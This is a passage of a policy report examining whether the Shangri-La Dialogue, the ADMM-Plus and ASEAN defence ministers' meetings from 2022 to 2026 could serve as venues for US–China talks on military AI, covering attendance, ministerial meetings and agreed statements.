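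The IISS says it owes no allegiance to any government, but at the Sherpa meeting each January, defence officials and officers from the participating countries help shape the agenda for the main event. ASEAN's secretary-general attends as a guest. In that role, Kao (2026) delivered *Remarks at the 23rd IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* on a panel with the defence ministers of New Zealand and Lithuania.

There is little sign that the AI companies' sponsorship has softened discussion of their products. In both 2024 and 2026, the IISS gave a seat to the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who wants a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. But sponsors gain access to the ministers who buy from them. No Chinese company was on the 2024 sponsor list, and Beijing had sanctioned Lockheed Martin and a part of RTX the year before for selling arms to Taiwan. Chinese officers have reason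 to be wary of debating limits on military AI at an event that its American suppliers help to fund.

### The ministers' record, 2022 to 2026

| Year | Head of the Chinese delegation | Contact between the two ministers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | A meeting of almost an hour | China cut military channels two months later |
| 2023 | Li Shangfu, defence minister | A handshake at the opening dinner | No substantive talks between ministers until April 2024 |
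| 2024 | Dong Jun, defence minister | A meeting of about 75 minutes | Theatre commanders spoke in September |
| 2025 | Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, National Defense University | None | The ministers met in Malaysia that autumn |
| 2026 | Major General Meng Xiangqing, National Defense University | None | Direct military talks went ahead in November |

Austin and Wei spent most of their June 2022 meeting on Taiwan. According to the Pentagon, Austin asked China to refrain from destabilising action towards the island and called for better communication in a crisis. They also discussed North Korea and Russia's war in Ukraine. A Chinese spokesman said Wei had warned that the PLA would fight to prevent Taiwan's independence. Neither account mentions AI, and the meeting produced no agreement. That weekend's public programme also included an IISS special session on maritime security, "from codes of conduct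 to crisis communication".

In 2023 Beijing turned down Austin's invitation to meet Li Shangfu because it wanted US sanctions on Li lifted first. The United States had imposed them in 2018, when Li ran the PLA's equipment department, for buying Russian fighters and air-defence missiles. The Pentagon said the sanctions did not prevent an official meeting. The two men shook hands at dinner but, by the Pentagon's account, had no substantive exchange. The near miss between the Chinese warship and the American destroyer happened in the Taiwan Strait the next day. Both ministers were still in Singapore, but they did not discuss it.

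Li lost his post that October, and Washington had no sanctions on his successor, Dong. Austin and Dong met on 31 May 2024. *China leaders skip Asia defense summit headlined by US* (Walsh and Abbugao, 2026) calls the meeting the first substantive face-to-face talks in 18 months. Austin complained about Chinese exercises around Taiwan and raised China's support for Russia's arms industry. Dong objected to American dealings with Taiwan. The Pentagon announced that they had also agreed to resume calls between theatre commanders in the coming months and to convene a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. The Geneva talks on AI had taken place two weeks before, but neither defence ministry's account of the meeting mentions AI.

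The 2024 meeting is the best evidence that the Dialogue works as a venue, although the presidents had already decided to restore military contact. The ministers used the meeting in Singapore to settle details, which Austin and Wei could not do in 2022, when relations were getting worse.

China sent no minister to the 2025 dialogue. Xinhua's *Shangri-La Dialogue 2025 kicks off in Singapore amid geopolitical tensions* (2025) announced a delegation from the PLA's National Defense University. The university's vice president, Hu Gangfeng, sat on a panel about maritime cooperation, according to IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor as US defense secretary, warned in his speech that the threat from China was real and could be imminent, and Beijing accused him of "vilifying" China.

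In 2026 China again sent scholars, this time led by Meng. The American delegation included Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, according to ADJ's *Singapore Hosts 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). Hegseth held meetings with Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, New Zealand and Japan, among others. *Inside War Secretary Pete Hegseth's Trip to Singapore* (Mitchell, 2026) follows him through the two days and records no meeting with a Chinese official.

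### What speakers said about military AI

The Shangri-La Dialogue first held a special session on AI and cyber warfare in 2018, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. IISS put cyber and technological competition on the programme in 2023 and included AI in a session title in 2024.

General Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, opened the 2024 session by promising that the United States would use AI responsibly, unlike countries that use it to control their societies. He cited the American-led political declaration on military AI, which 55 countries, but not China, had endorsed. No Chinese official was on the panel to respond. Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan was more concerned about the technology spreading to others, including armed groups and private companies, and asked for common rules on regulation, transparency and access. Admiral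 Rob Bauer, NATO's senior military officer, pointed out that soldiers in Ukraine were still fighting from trenches with artillery. Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, said that AI was already influencing targeting at a scale beyond human cognitive capacity, and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

An American and a Chinese speaker did share a platform the day before, at a session on deterrence. Paparo named AI as one of several new challenges to deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said that mutual confidence would give the two countries a good basis for working together on problems such as AI. If trust has to come first, as in Cui's account, the two militaries can hardly build it by starting with a small measure, such as notice of a drone test, and keeping to it.

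In his speech that Sunday, Defence Minister Dong called for stronger security governance of new technologies and told countries to reject "technology blockades". Chinese diplomats had just made the same complaint in Geneva about American chip controls, a dispute that had held back the civilian talks.

The 2025 programme covered technology more broadly. In a plenary on cyberspace, outer space and the seabed, ministers from New Zealand, France and Finland called for updated rules, according to The Star's *Cyber, space, sea threats require new rules, more cooperation* (2025).

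By 2026 AI came up in almost every session, according to Mothership, whose reporters watched most of the public programme. Vietnam's president, To Lam, raised it in the opening keynote. The longest discussion took place in a session on threats to strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have no reason to strike first. Meng said there that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the opening days of their war with Iran. He said AI might make armed forces more effective but could also take a war in an uncontrolled direction.

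Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, said that when software shortens the time between seeing a threat and acting on it, a person can't evaluate the situation fast enough. "People will act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme," he added, according to Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026). The Dutch defence chief, General Onno Eichelsheim, agreed that AI could cause escalation but said that armies would use it regardless, as Ukraine already did to anticipate Russian attacks. Spoljaric, who had returned to the forum with still no treaty in place, said, "We don't know where the trigger is pulled."

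Meng had criticised American conduct, but American officers also recognise the danger he described, so his remarks could have started a useful exchange. However, Bloomberg names no American on the panel, and the only remedy it reports from Meng is that other countries should adopt China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Raja Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin of Malaysia's National Security Council compared AI with mobile phones, whose technical standards once differed from country to country and later converged. He said AI standards should also converge, but he did not expect this to happen soon.

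### Hegseth's speech and what he said afterwards

The Pentagon's text of Hegseth's speech, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Hegseth, 2026), does not mention AI. He spent most of the speech on allies' defence budgets. He was friendlier towards China than the year before, and said that American officers were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often. He called these contacts "a practical guardrail" that could reduce the risk of miscalculation. He also criticised the forum itself, calling for "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs."

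Meng spoke later the same day and called for a "healthy, stable and sustainable" relationship between the two militaries (Jiang, 2026, *Calls for China, US to build stable military ties*). The two speakers nearly agreed on the value of military contact, but they spoke in separate rooms, and only one of them had any authority over such contact.

That evening Hegseth spoke to reporters at the US Embassy. He told the Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to keep talking about guardrails on AI. "Guardrail conversations are productive between two strong countries," he said, and added that his department's job was "to run the fastest". Mitchell's *Hegseth* (2026) describes an even looser agreement, to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together. According to the same report, Trump and Xi had talked about keeping the most powerful models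 away from bad actors, which is mainly a civilian problem.

The remark was not a commitment, but it was a rare sign of Pentagon interest in an AI dialogue that the Treasury came to lead. Hegseth had been in Beijing for the summit and knew what the presidents had discussed. If Dong had been in Singapore, the two could have asked their staffs to decide what a guardrail would mean for a drone or a missile battery.

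### Why China stopped sending its minister

Benjamin Ho of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies writes that China has always seen the Dialogue as a stage for Western views. He says it prefers the Xiangshan Forum, which it holds in Beijing each autumn and where it sets the agenda. The Dialogue's sponsors and the questions from the floor give that view some support, but they were much the same in 2022, 2023 and 2024, when China did send its defence minister.

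Chinese defence ministers have attended only five of the 23 dialogues, in 2011, 2019 and each year from 2022 to 2024. Generals or academics led the delegation in the other years. Against that record, the ministers' absences in 2025 and 2026 look less like a boycott.

A more specific explanation is the purges in the Chinese armed forces. Courts have given both Wei and Li suspended death sentences for corruption. Foreign military attachés told Kok and Torode that the 2026 delegation could expect pointed questions about how the removal of so many senior officers had affected the PLA. Jennifer Parker, an Australian defence scholar, called speaking in public "a poisoned chalice" for any Chinese defence minister. Fear of questions would explain why Dong avoided Singapore in 2025 but met Hegseth a few months later in Malaysia, at a meeting of governments with no audience. It does not explain why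 China sent only an attaché to the same meeting in 2026.

Dong may have stayed away that year because Trump and Xi had met in Beijing two weeks before the Dialogue, leaving him little to gain from another conversation in Singapore. But he also stayed away in May 2025, when the two presidents had not yet met in Trump's second term. William Choong of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore think tank, told Walsh and Abbugao that China is now powerful enough that it need not send its minister "to brave a fusillade of questions", which would explain both absences.

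Probably several of these reasons contributed, and the public questioning was the most constant. If so, changing the format might do more to bring Dong back than a warmer invitation. The IISS could let a minister speak without taking questions, but that would remove part of what attracts the other delegates.

The Xiangshan Forum can't easily take the Dialogue's place because American defence secretaries do not go to it. Each country sends its minister, if it sends one, to the conference where its officials are more comfortable. In 2024 the Pentagon sent a deputy assistant secretary, Michael Chase, to Xiangshan, where he could talk to PLA policy officials but not to Dong as an equal.

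### Whether staying away costs China anything

Ho argues that by leaving the platform to Hegseth, China let Washington tell the region what to expect from its partners, and that no Chinese minister was there to answer Japan's defence minister when he mocked Beijing's charge of "new militarism". He concludes that American allies are likely to strengthen their forces alongside the United States. Some delegates resented the minister's absence because, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Hegseth Applauds Allies, Prods China at Shangri-La Dialogue* notes, they see the weekend as a rare chance to have the region's defence chiefs in one room.

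Chinese commentators reply that China took part and did well. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, presented Meng's speech as part of a campaign for fairer global security governance. Chinese representatives spoke at two of the three special sessions, and Chinese delegates asked questions all weekend. Singapore's minister, Chan Chun Sing, objected when journalists called the delegation low-level.

Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argues in *Does Pete Hegseth's volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?* (2026) that Hegseth changed his tone because of Trump's visit to Beijing. Although China's defence minister stayed away, Hegseth's speech did not mention Taiwan, and Rory Medcalf, an Australian security scholar, told Fortune (2026) that it was perhaps the least confrontational by any US administration in the Dialogue's history.

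Ho has the stronger case on influence over the region's smaller states, because they were the audience for Hegseth's speech and cannot count on a summit with Xi. Zhou is probably right that the summit mattered more for relations with Washington. Neither argument fully covers military AI. Xi and Trump can agree on a principle, but Meng could not negotiate what it would require of the PLA, and China had sent nobody more senior.

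### How the Dialogue does on the four tests

The right officials have attended the dialogue, but not reliably. Both countries' defence ministers came each year from 2022 to 2024, and they held talks in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2023. Since 2023, only the United States has sent someone with authority over forces. Dong does not command troops, but the calls between theatre commanders that followed his meeting with Austin show that a Chinese minister can help restart contact between those who do.

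The Dialogue's strength is that two delegations can meet privately, without a chairman, a note-taker from a third country or a joint statement to draft. That suits a first conversation about AI, in which each side might want to find out what worries the other before putting anything in writing. Either side can also easily refuse to meet, because the host has no standing to insist.

The meetings since 2022 have produced no joint US–China text. The two defence ministries issued separate accounts of the Austin–Wei and Austin–Dong talks, each stressing its own complaints. Smaller groups have reached agreements. At the 2026 Dialogue, 17 countries launched a voluntary framework for protecting undersea cables and other infrastructure, and the United States, Britain and Australia announced a joint project on uncrewed underwater vehicles. Chan wants more such "coalitions of the able and willing",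 and mentioned AI as a subject on which they could build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries*. Such a coalition could publish rules for military AI at a future Dialogue without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but rules that left out either country would not govern an encounter between US and Chinese drones.

Work between meetings has to happen outside the Dialogue. After the 2024 talks, the two militaries followed up through their own channels, which had reopened by then. In a year when China had closed those channels, the ministers could still have met in Singapore, but their militaries could not have followed up that way.

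Hegseth's complaint that the region needs fewer conferences is partly fair when a conference is just a weekend of speeches. A later commentary from RSIS (2026) defends such meetings as "invaluable for risk reduction and norm formation", particularly where digital threats make misunderstandings more likely. For the United States and China, that value depends on whether their defence ministers meet. An hour together in 2027 could be enough to put AI on the agenda of the crisis communications working group, if China sends its minister and one of the two raises the subject.

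## The ADMM-Plus defence ministers' meetings

China's defence ministers have attended the ADMM-Plus far more often than the Shangri-La Dialogue. They went to eleven of the first twelve ADMM-Plus sessions, according to Guo and Liu (2026) in *China sends defense attaché to ADMM-Plus; Philippines to blame for participation downgrade*. The absence of public questioning probably explains much of the difference. Their attendance has not guaranteed talks with the United States, though. The two countries' defence ministers talked privately at only two of the last five meetings, and the published accounts of those talks do not mention AI. In October 2026 China sent only the defence attaché from its embassy in Manila.

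### A declaration lost in Kuala Lumpur

In November 2015 Malaysia, as chair, had a draft joint declaration and had scheduled a signing ceremony. A week earlier an American destroyer had sailed close to Subi Reef, one of several reefs in the South China Sea that China had built up into artificial islands. The United States and Japan wanted the declaration to mention the dispute over those waters. China wanted to leave it out and, according to a senior American defence official, lobbied ASEAN's members to do so. The ministers could not agree, and Malaysia cancelled the ceremony.

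China's defence ministry said that ASEAN and China had already agreed on the text of the joint declaration, and that countries from outside the region had then tried to force in a subject the ministers had not discussed. The American official preferred no declaration to one that ignored China's island-building. Malaysia's defence minister, Hishammuddin Hussein, issued a chairman's statement instead, and said that a joint declaration would not have resolved the territorial claims.

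Under the consensus rule, a government that objects to one sentence must withhold its agreement from the whole text to block it. The chair usually softens or cuts the sentence, which works if no other government insists on keeping it. In 2015, China rejected any mention of the South China Sea in the declaration, while the United States insisted on including one. The chair could not find a compromise, so the whole declaration failed, including the paragraphs on practical cooperation that nobody opposed.

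A paragraph on military AI could fail in the same way. Suppose American and Chinese officials agreed in the spring on a sentence about keeping a person in charge of any decision to fire on a crewed ship, and the chair put it into that autumn's declaration. A dispute over a passage about a reef could block the whole declaration, even though neither government had changed its mind about AI. A separate statement on AI would be safer because it would give the governments less to disagree about, although either could still withhold its agreement to win a concession on something else.

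Ten years later, in November 2025, the ADMM-Plus ministers met in the same city and did adopt a joint statement. They urged governments to exercise self-restraint, respect freedom of navigation and follow the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but did not name the South China Sea. Washington and Beijing could each read this as describing the other's duties. The ministers also promised timely communication through the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure, a set of links between defence ministries. The statement does not mention AI, though the phrase "current and emerging security challenges" is broad enough to include it.

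### Private talks between the two ministers

The best evidence that the ADMM-Plus can substitute for direct US–China military talks when those break down comes from 2018. After the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu that September, China recalled its navy chief from a visit to America and postponed a round of military talks. On 30 September a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer USS Decatur near a disputed reef. A planned visit to Beijing by James Mattis, then US defence secretary, fell through.

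Mattis and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, met in Singapore on 18 October, on the sidelines of the ADMM-Plus. Three weeks later Wei was in Washington for a security dialogue that the two governments had put off. Neither man had given way on the sanctions or the South China Sea, but they had resumed contact without either having to visit the other's capital first, which is what supporters of regional forums hope for.

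The record since 2022 is weaker.

| Meeting | Head of the Chinese delegation | Private talks with the US defence secretary | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siem Reap, November 2022 | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes, with Lloyd Austin | Regular channels stayed closed; China refused a call in February 2023 |
| Jakarta, November 2023 | A defence ministry delegation; China had no minister | None announced | Biden and Xi restored military contact the same day, in California |
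| Vientiane, November 2024 | Dong Jun, defence minister | China declined | The ministers' next conversation was a video call in September 2025 |
| Kuala Lumpur, October–November 2025 | Dong Jun, defence minister | Yes, with Pete Hegseth | In September 2026 the two sides promised a memorandum on crisis communication |
| Cebu, October 2026 | Senior Captain Yang Lei, defence attaché | None reported | Crisis talks in Washington four days later |

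Austin and Wei met in Siem Reap for about an hour and a half, three months after China had cancelled the regular talks. According to the Pentagon, Austin raised Taiwan, North Korea, the war in Ukraine and dangerous flying by Chinese pilots, and asked for a dialogue on reducing "strategic risk". Officials generally use that term for nuclear dangers. It could have included AI in nuclear command, but neither the Pentagon's account nor the Chinese one mentions AI. In the Chinese account, Wei called Taiwan a red line that the United States must not cross.

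Biden and Xi had met in Bali eight days before, and both ministers said they wanted to keep communicating, but the cancelled channels stayed closed. The 2018 meeting in Singapore had helped the two governments resume a postponed dialogue that they were ready to restart. In 2022, however, Beijing had not yet decided to reopen any channels, and the ministers could not make that decision for Xi.

In Jakarta a year later, Austin had no counterpart because China had dismissed Li three weeks earlier and did not appoint Dong until the end of December. China's defence ministry sent a delegation, but neither government announced any talks between the delegation and Austin. The two presidents made the important decisions that day at their summit in California.

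Dong travelled to Vientiane in November 2024 but refused to meet Austin. A senior American defence official told reporters that China had cited US arms sales to Taiwan (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). In late October the United States had approved the sale of radars worth up to $828 million and air-defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. The official doubted that this was the real reason and pointed to other reasons China had given for breaking off talks, including sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit. China's defence ministry publicly gave the same Taiwan explanation, saying the United States could not harm China's core interests and then expect military exchanges to continue as if nothing had happened.

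The American official may have been right that Beijing would have found another reason. But the arms sales were recent, and China had halted arms-control talks over the same issue that July. Whatever China's motive, the timing was bad for military AI, because Biden and Xi had agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons in Lima only five days before the session in Vientiane. Austin and Dong could have asked their staffs to work out what it meant for early-warning systems, or at least agreed on who should discuss it. Instead, Austin left office in January without speaking to Dong again. Robertson notes that American officials expected little from such meetings beyond the habit of talking.

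Hegseth and Dong got off to a better start when they met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, the day after Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea. Hegseth said he had raised China's activities around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. According to the Chinese account, Dong asked for more communication on policy and told the United States to be careful about Taiwan. After a second conversation that weekend, Hegseth wrote that the two had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" any problems and that more meetings would follow, but he did not mention AI.

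It is hard to trace what became of those channels. Officers met in Hawaii a few weeks later under the MMCA, but that channel already existed. The crisis memorandum that the two governments promised in September 2026 is closer to what Hegseth described. Reaching that promise took eleven months and two more presidential meetings, and as of November neither side had announced signing the memorandum.

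Hegseth also warned ASEAN's ministers about China's maritime claims that same weekend. An official forum lets a minister criticise a rival in the plenary and still have a friendly conversation with him in a side room. That could help a discussion of AI, since neither minister would have to give up his public position to take part.

The meeting's date also helps. In each year from 2022 to 2025, the American and Chinese presidents met at most eight days before the defence ministers gathered, because Asia's main summits cluster in the autumn. The ministers could therefore take up what their leaders had just agreed, although Dong turned down that opportunity in Vientiane, days after the presidents met in Lima.

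### An attaché in Cebu

A quarrel between China and the host, the Philippines, overshadowed the 2026 meeting, held on 29 October in Lapu-Lapu City, near Cebu. Gilberto Teodoro, the Philippine defence secretary, chaired the meeting. He had suspended direct contact with China's military soon after taking office in 2023, according to China Daily's *A late invitation, a regional cost* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper. China imposed sanctions on him in June 2026. Days before the meeting, the Philippine military shadowed a Chinese aircraft carrier group through waters off the southern Philippines, as AsiaOne's *Hegseth reassures Southeast Asia of US commitment, pledges stronger defence ties* (2026) reported.

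On 14 October the Philippine public broadcaster reported that Teodoro thought it would be difficult to invite China under the circumstances, but that China might take part in some other way. On 23 October he told journalists that his department had notified Beijing of the meeting the day before, giving China seven days' notice. He did not know whether anyone would come, according to *菲週辦東盟防長會議 邀請中國國防部長參加* (2026), a report in the Manila Chinese-language newspaper 菲律宾商报. On 27 October China's defence ministry said that Senior Captain Yang Lei, the attaché in Manila, would represent the country, according to *China to send defense attaché to ASEAN meeting in Philippines* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon.

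Chinese state media called this the lowest level of representation China had sent since the first ADMM-Plus in 2010. Teodoro was at the venue to receive ministers and other representatives, but a defence undersecretary, Ignacio Madriaga, welcomed Yang. A Philippine newspaper treated this as a snub. Ray Powell, an American maritime security analyst, saw nothing wrong with it, writing that ministers and attachés "are NOT 'counterparts'" (quoted in Angeles, 2026, *Expert backs Gibo's snub of Chinese defense attaché in Cebu*).

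Yang's job limited him more than his rank did. As a senior captain in the Chinese navy, he ranked equally with Wang Wei, the senior colonel who held the crisis talks in Washington the following week. But Wang handles relations with the Americas, while Yang handles military relations with the Philippines. China had not sent Yang to Cebu to discuss drones or targeting software with the United States.

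Hegseth also went to Cebu, where he met ASEAN's ministers on 28 October and proposed a framework for US–ASEAN defence cooperation. He and Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, agreed to work on defending the "first island chain", the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. AsiaOne reported that he was expected at the wider meeting the next day. According to Global Times' *How the Philippines put up barriers to China's participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026), he skipped it, and nine countries, including Indonesia, Thailand, Cambodia and Russia, sent no minister.

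The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and had an obvious interest in making the session look badly attended. It relied partly on unnamed participants, but also on the governments' news releases, which others can check. If its account is right, Asia's most senior official defence forum met without the American or the Chinese defence minister. Hegseth might have stayed if Dong had been coming.

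### Was China snubbing the host or the forum?

On the day of the meeting, China's defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, blamed the host, accusing a "self-serving" Philippine politician of putting obstacles in China's way. He also called the ADMM-Plus the highest-level and largest defence forum in the Asia-Pacific, according to China Military Online's *The Philippines Abuses Chairmanship to Put up Obstacles to China's Participation* (2026), and said that China had shown its support for ASEAN by attending at all. Global Times cited an unnamed source as saying that Philippine officials had made clear at preparatory meetings that they were reluctant to invite China, and that many ASEAN countries had objected. Teodoro replied that no ASEAN member had raised such a concern with him.

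The late notice is the best-supported part of China's complaint, because Teodoro gave the date himself, but it explains less than Beijing suggests. Seven days' notice is too short for most ministers, but a general from the defence ministry could have made the trip. In 2023, when China had no defence minister, it still sent a delegation from Beijing. AsiaOne's *Philippines-China tensions resurface at the close of ASEAN defence gathering* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation, that Dong was probably at an important Communist Party meeting that week. The meeting could have kept Dong and other senior officers at home, but hardly everyone who might have replaced him. China therefore seems to have sent an attaché to make a point.

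The rival explanation is that China was making a point about the forum itself. In Global Times' *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026), Chinese scholars complain that the meeting has become an exercise in building blocs against China. One of them, Dai Fan of Jinan University, cites the agreement between Hegseth and Koizumi. If China's leaders share this view, they may expect the same treatment under any chair and see little reason to send a minister again. But Dai objects that some countries have departed from the forum's founding purpose, which she describes with approval, and people who have given up on an institution don't usually defend its original purpose.

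China's behaviour elsewhere fits the first explanation better. In September 2026, three months after it sanctioned Teodoro, China joined the other eighteen ADMM-Plus members in Trident Resolve, an exercise in Indonesia that covered disaster relief, military medicine and cyber security. Ding Duo, a scholar at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, told Guo and Liu that the downgrade reflected the state of relations with the Philippines. Beijing was not avoiding the Americans either, since Wang Wei flew to Washington days later. China Daily counted "a possible China-US defense ministerial meeting" among the things lost in Cebu, which suggests that Beijing still values the venue. Some Philippine coverage also regretted the lost opportunity but blamed Beijing. *China's absence at PH-hosted defense meet seen as missed chance* (Guay, 2026) reported the view that China had passed up a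 chance to deal directly with its neighbours.

The next session, under Singapore's chairmanship in 2027, will be a fairer test of China's attitude to the forum. Singapore has no claim in the South China Sea, and China has imposed no sanctions on its defence minister. If China gets its invitation in good time and sends its own minister, the problem in 2026 was almost certainly with the Philippines. If it sends an attaché again, that would suggest it has doubts about the forum. However, the Communist Party is due to hold its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027, and if the dates clash, the minister will have a good excuse to stay away. The substitute's rank would then be better evidence than the minister's absence, as would the seniority of the officials China sends to preparatory meetings earlier in the year, when the congress is no obstacle.

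China may also have had less use for the meeting in 2026 because Xi was seeing Trump regularly and the military channels were open. This would be easier to judge in a year when US–China relations were bad. After cutting its military channels with the United States in August 2022, China still sent Wei to meet Austin at the ADMM-Plus three months later. If China sent its minister again after another rupture, the minister's absence from Cebu would look as much like a sign of good relations with Washington as of bad relations with Manila.

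### AI drops off the agenda

AI had been one of the Philippines' stated interests for its year as chair. When the defence department launched its programme in December 2025, a deputy read out remarks by Teodoro that committed the country to building on progress in "key areas" including AI, maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, according to Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN*.

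Ten months later, AI was not among the three priorities that Teodoro set out in his opening remarks in Cebu. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) describes the first as respect for international law, including the law of the sea. The second was to continue the forum's practical work, where he mentioned maritime security, disasters, undersea infrastructure and exchanges between young officials. The third covered food and energy supplies and the safety of migrant workers and seafarers caught up in foreign wars. The agenda he gave journalists the week before also omitted AI, but included the observers ASEAN had sent to monitor the ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand.

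ASEAN's own ministers had adopted two documents on 28 October. One marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, the region's basic agreement on peaceful relations. The other, a joint declaration, *Navigating Our Future Together*, marked twenty years of the ADMM. Angeles says that they reaffirmed shared principles, regional cooperation and ASEAN centrality, and reports nothing in them about AI. Only the eleven ASEAN members adopted them, so even a strong paragraph on AI would not have committed the United States or China. She lists no text adopted by all nineteen governments. Singapore's summary of the wider session, quoted by AsiaOne, describes an exchange of views on geopolitics and regional security and does not mention AI either.

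Other emergencies probably drew attention away from the subject. The war with Iran had disrupted oil supplies since February, and the Philippines was preoccupied with China's ships. The drafting schedule would have made it hard to revive the subject late in the year. Bernama's *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives* (2026) reports that on 29 June, four months before the two ministers' meetings, officials were already reviewing the texts for both. A government that wants ministers to adopt something on AI in the autumn needs wording ready by the spring, and must then keep the chair interested despite whatever happens over the summer.

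### What the meeting can offer

On the first of the four tests, whether the right officials attend, the ADMM-Plus did better than the Shangri-La Dialogue until 2026. A Chinese minister came almost every year and could give instructions to the offices that run military diplomacy. A dispute over Taiwan can block talks at the ADMM-Plus just as it can close a direct channel, and one kept Dong from meeting Austin in Vientiane. The ADMM-Plus has the added risk that a dispute between China and the host will keep the minister away. In Cebu, an argument between Beijing and Manila did so, and would have prevented an American from raising AI with Dong there.

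That particular risk should ease for a while. The next two chairs in alphabetical order are Singapore and Thailand, and neither claims any of the South China Sea. Even a chair with a rival claim need not be a problem, since Malaysia has one and Dong went to Kuala Lumpur in 2025. China's quarrel with Teodoro had become personal, unlike its disagreements with Malaysia.

The ADMM-Plus offers as much privacy as the Shangri-La Dialogue, and either side can just as easily refuse to meet. When Dong declined to meet Austin in 2024, Laos, as host, could do nothing about it.

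On the third test, the ADMM-Plus has an advantage that the Shangri-La Dialogue lacks, because the United States and China have both adopted its texts. The 2025 statement shows that they can still do so if the wording is general enough. The 2015 failure is a reason to keep AI out of any declaration that must also address the South China Sea. Neither government has yet proposed a separate text on AI for the ministers to adopt.

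The forum has many working groups, but they include all nineteen members, which makes it hard to use them to follow up on a US–China agreement. If Hegseth and Dong agreed at a side meeting to notify each other of drone tests, they could not hand the details to a working group without involving seventeen other governments, including Russia and several American allies. They would have to assign the work to their own officials, as Mattis and Wei did in 2018, and that depends on China being willing to let those officials meet.

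## The ASEAN defence ministers' statements on AI

On 26 February 2025, at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in the defence sector. The United States and China took no part because neither belongs to the ADMM. The statement is still the closest the region's defence meetings have come to an agreed position on military AI, and a text for the ADMM-Plus would probably borrow from it.

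### Was there a second statement?

On 30 October 2025 Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said that the meetings about to open in Kuala Lumpur would adopt a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*. This would be the ministers' second statement on AI. Since the ADMM and the ADMM-Plus were both about to meet, a reader could easily have concluded that all nineteen governments, including the United States and China, would adopt it.

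Khaled was almost certainly referring to the Penang text. In the declaration they adopted the next day (ADMM, 2025), ASEAN's ministers welcomed a joint statement on AI dated 26 February. MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025) reports a new joint statement from that session, but it concerned ASEAN's political and security plan. Khaled also told reporters about 25 initiatives, "a record for a single year", so he was probably counting the February statement as part of Malaysia's output as chair.

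The ADMM-Plus met a day later and did not mention AI in its *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025). The nineteen governments did support ASEAN's efforts to carry out the same political and security plan, which the Penang statement describes as dealing partly with the misuse of AI. The United States and China were among them, but their support for ASEAN's plan does not amount to a position on their own weapons.

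Earlier ADMM-Plus meetings did not take up AI either. The ADMM's online list of ADMM-Plus declarations and statements from 2013 to 2025 includes texts on terrorism, confidence-building, natural disasters and the role of women in peace and security, but none with AI in its title. The 2022 declaration, reproduced in MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), begins with a list of threats that includes cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics but not AI. An older text may mention AI in passing, but the United States and China have never adopted an ADMM-Plus statement devoted to it. The Manila Joint Declaration of October 2026 is not such a statement, since only ASEAN's ministers adopted it.

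### What the ministers recognised

The Penang statement, published by ASEAN (2025), is three pages long. Thirteen introductory paragraphs set out what the ministers recognise, and four commitments follow.

The ministers begin by mentioning their retreat, the complexity of "non-traditional" security challenges, and ASEAN's work on those challenges with outside partners. ASEAN officials use "non-traditional" for problems such as piracy, disasters and pandemics, as opposed to war between states. ASEAN's eleven members can discuss such problems comfortably despite their disputes with one another, but the term would not cover a confrontation between an American destroyer and a Chinese drone.

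The statement's next three paragraphs cover existing policy. The ministers cite ASEAN's long-term security plan and its civilian work on AI, including a guide to AI governance and ethics written for commercial and other non-military uses. They also note two UN texts from 2024: the Pact for the Future, in which world leaders agreed to keep assessing the risks of military AI, and a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

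The seventh paragraph covers the dangers of AI in the most detail. The ministers accept that AI can make weapons more precise, but list its risks as "an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and lowering the threshold for conflict". Overdependence could lead a ship's captain to trust the software instead of making a radio call. The threshold for conflict could fall if governments sent drones where they would hesitate to send a crew. The ministers then call for further study of how AI affects international stability, non-proliferation and disarmament, and praise its potential to transform the defence sector.

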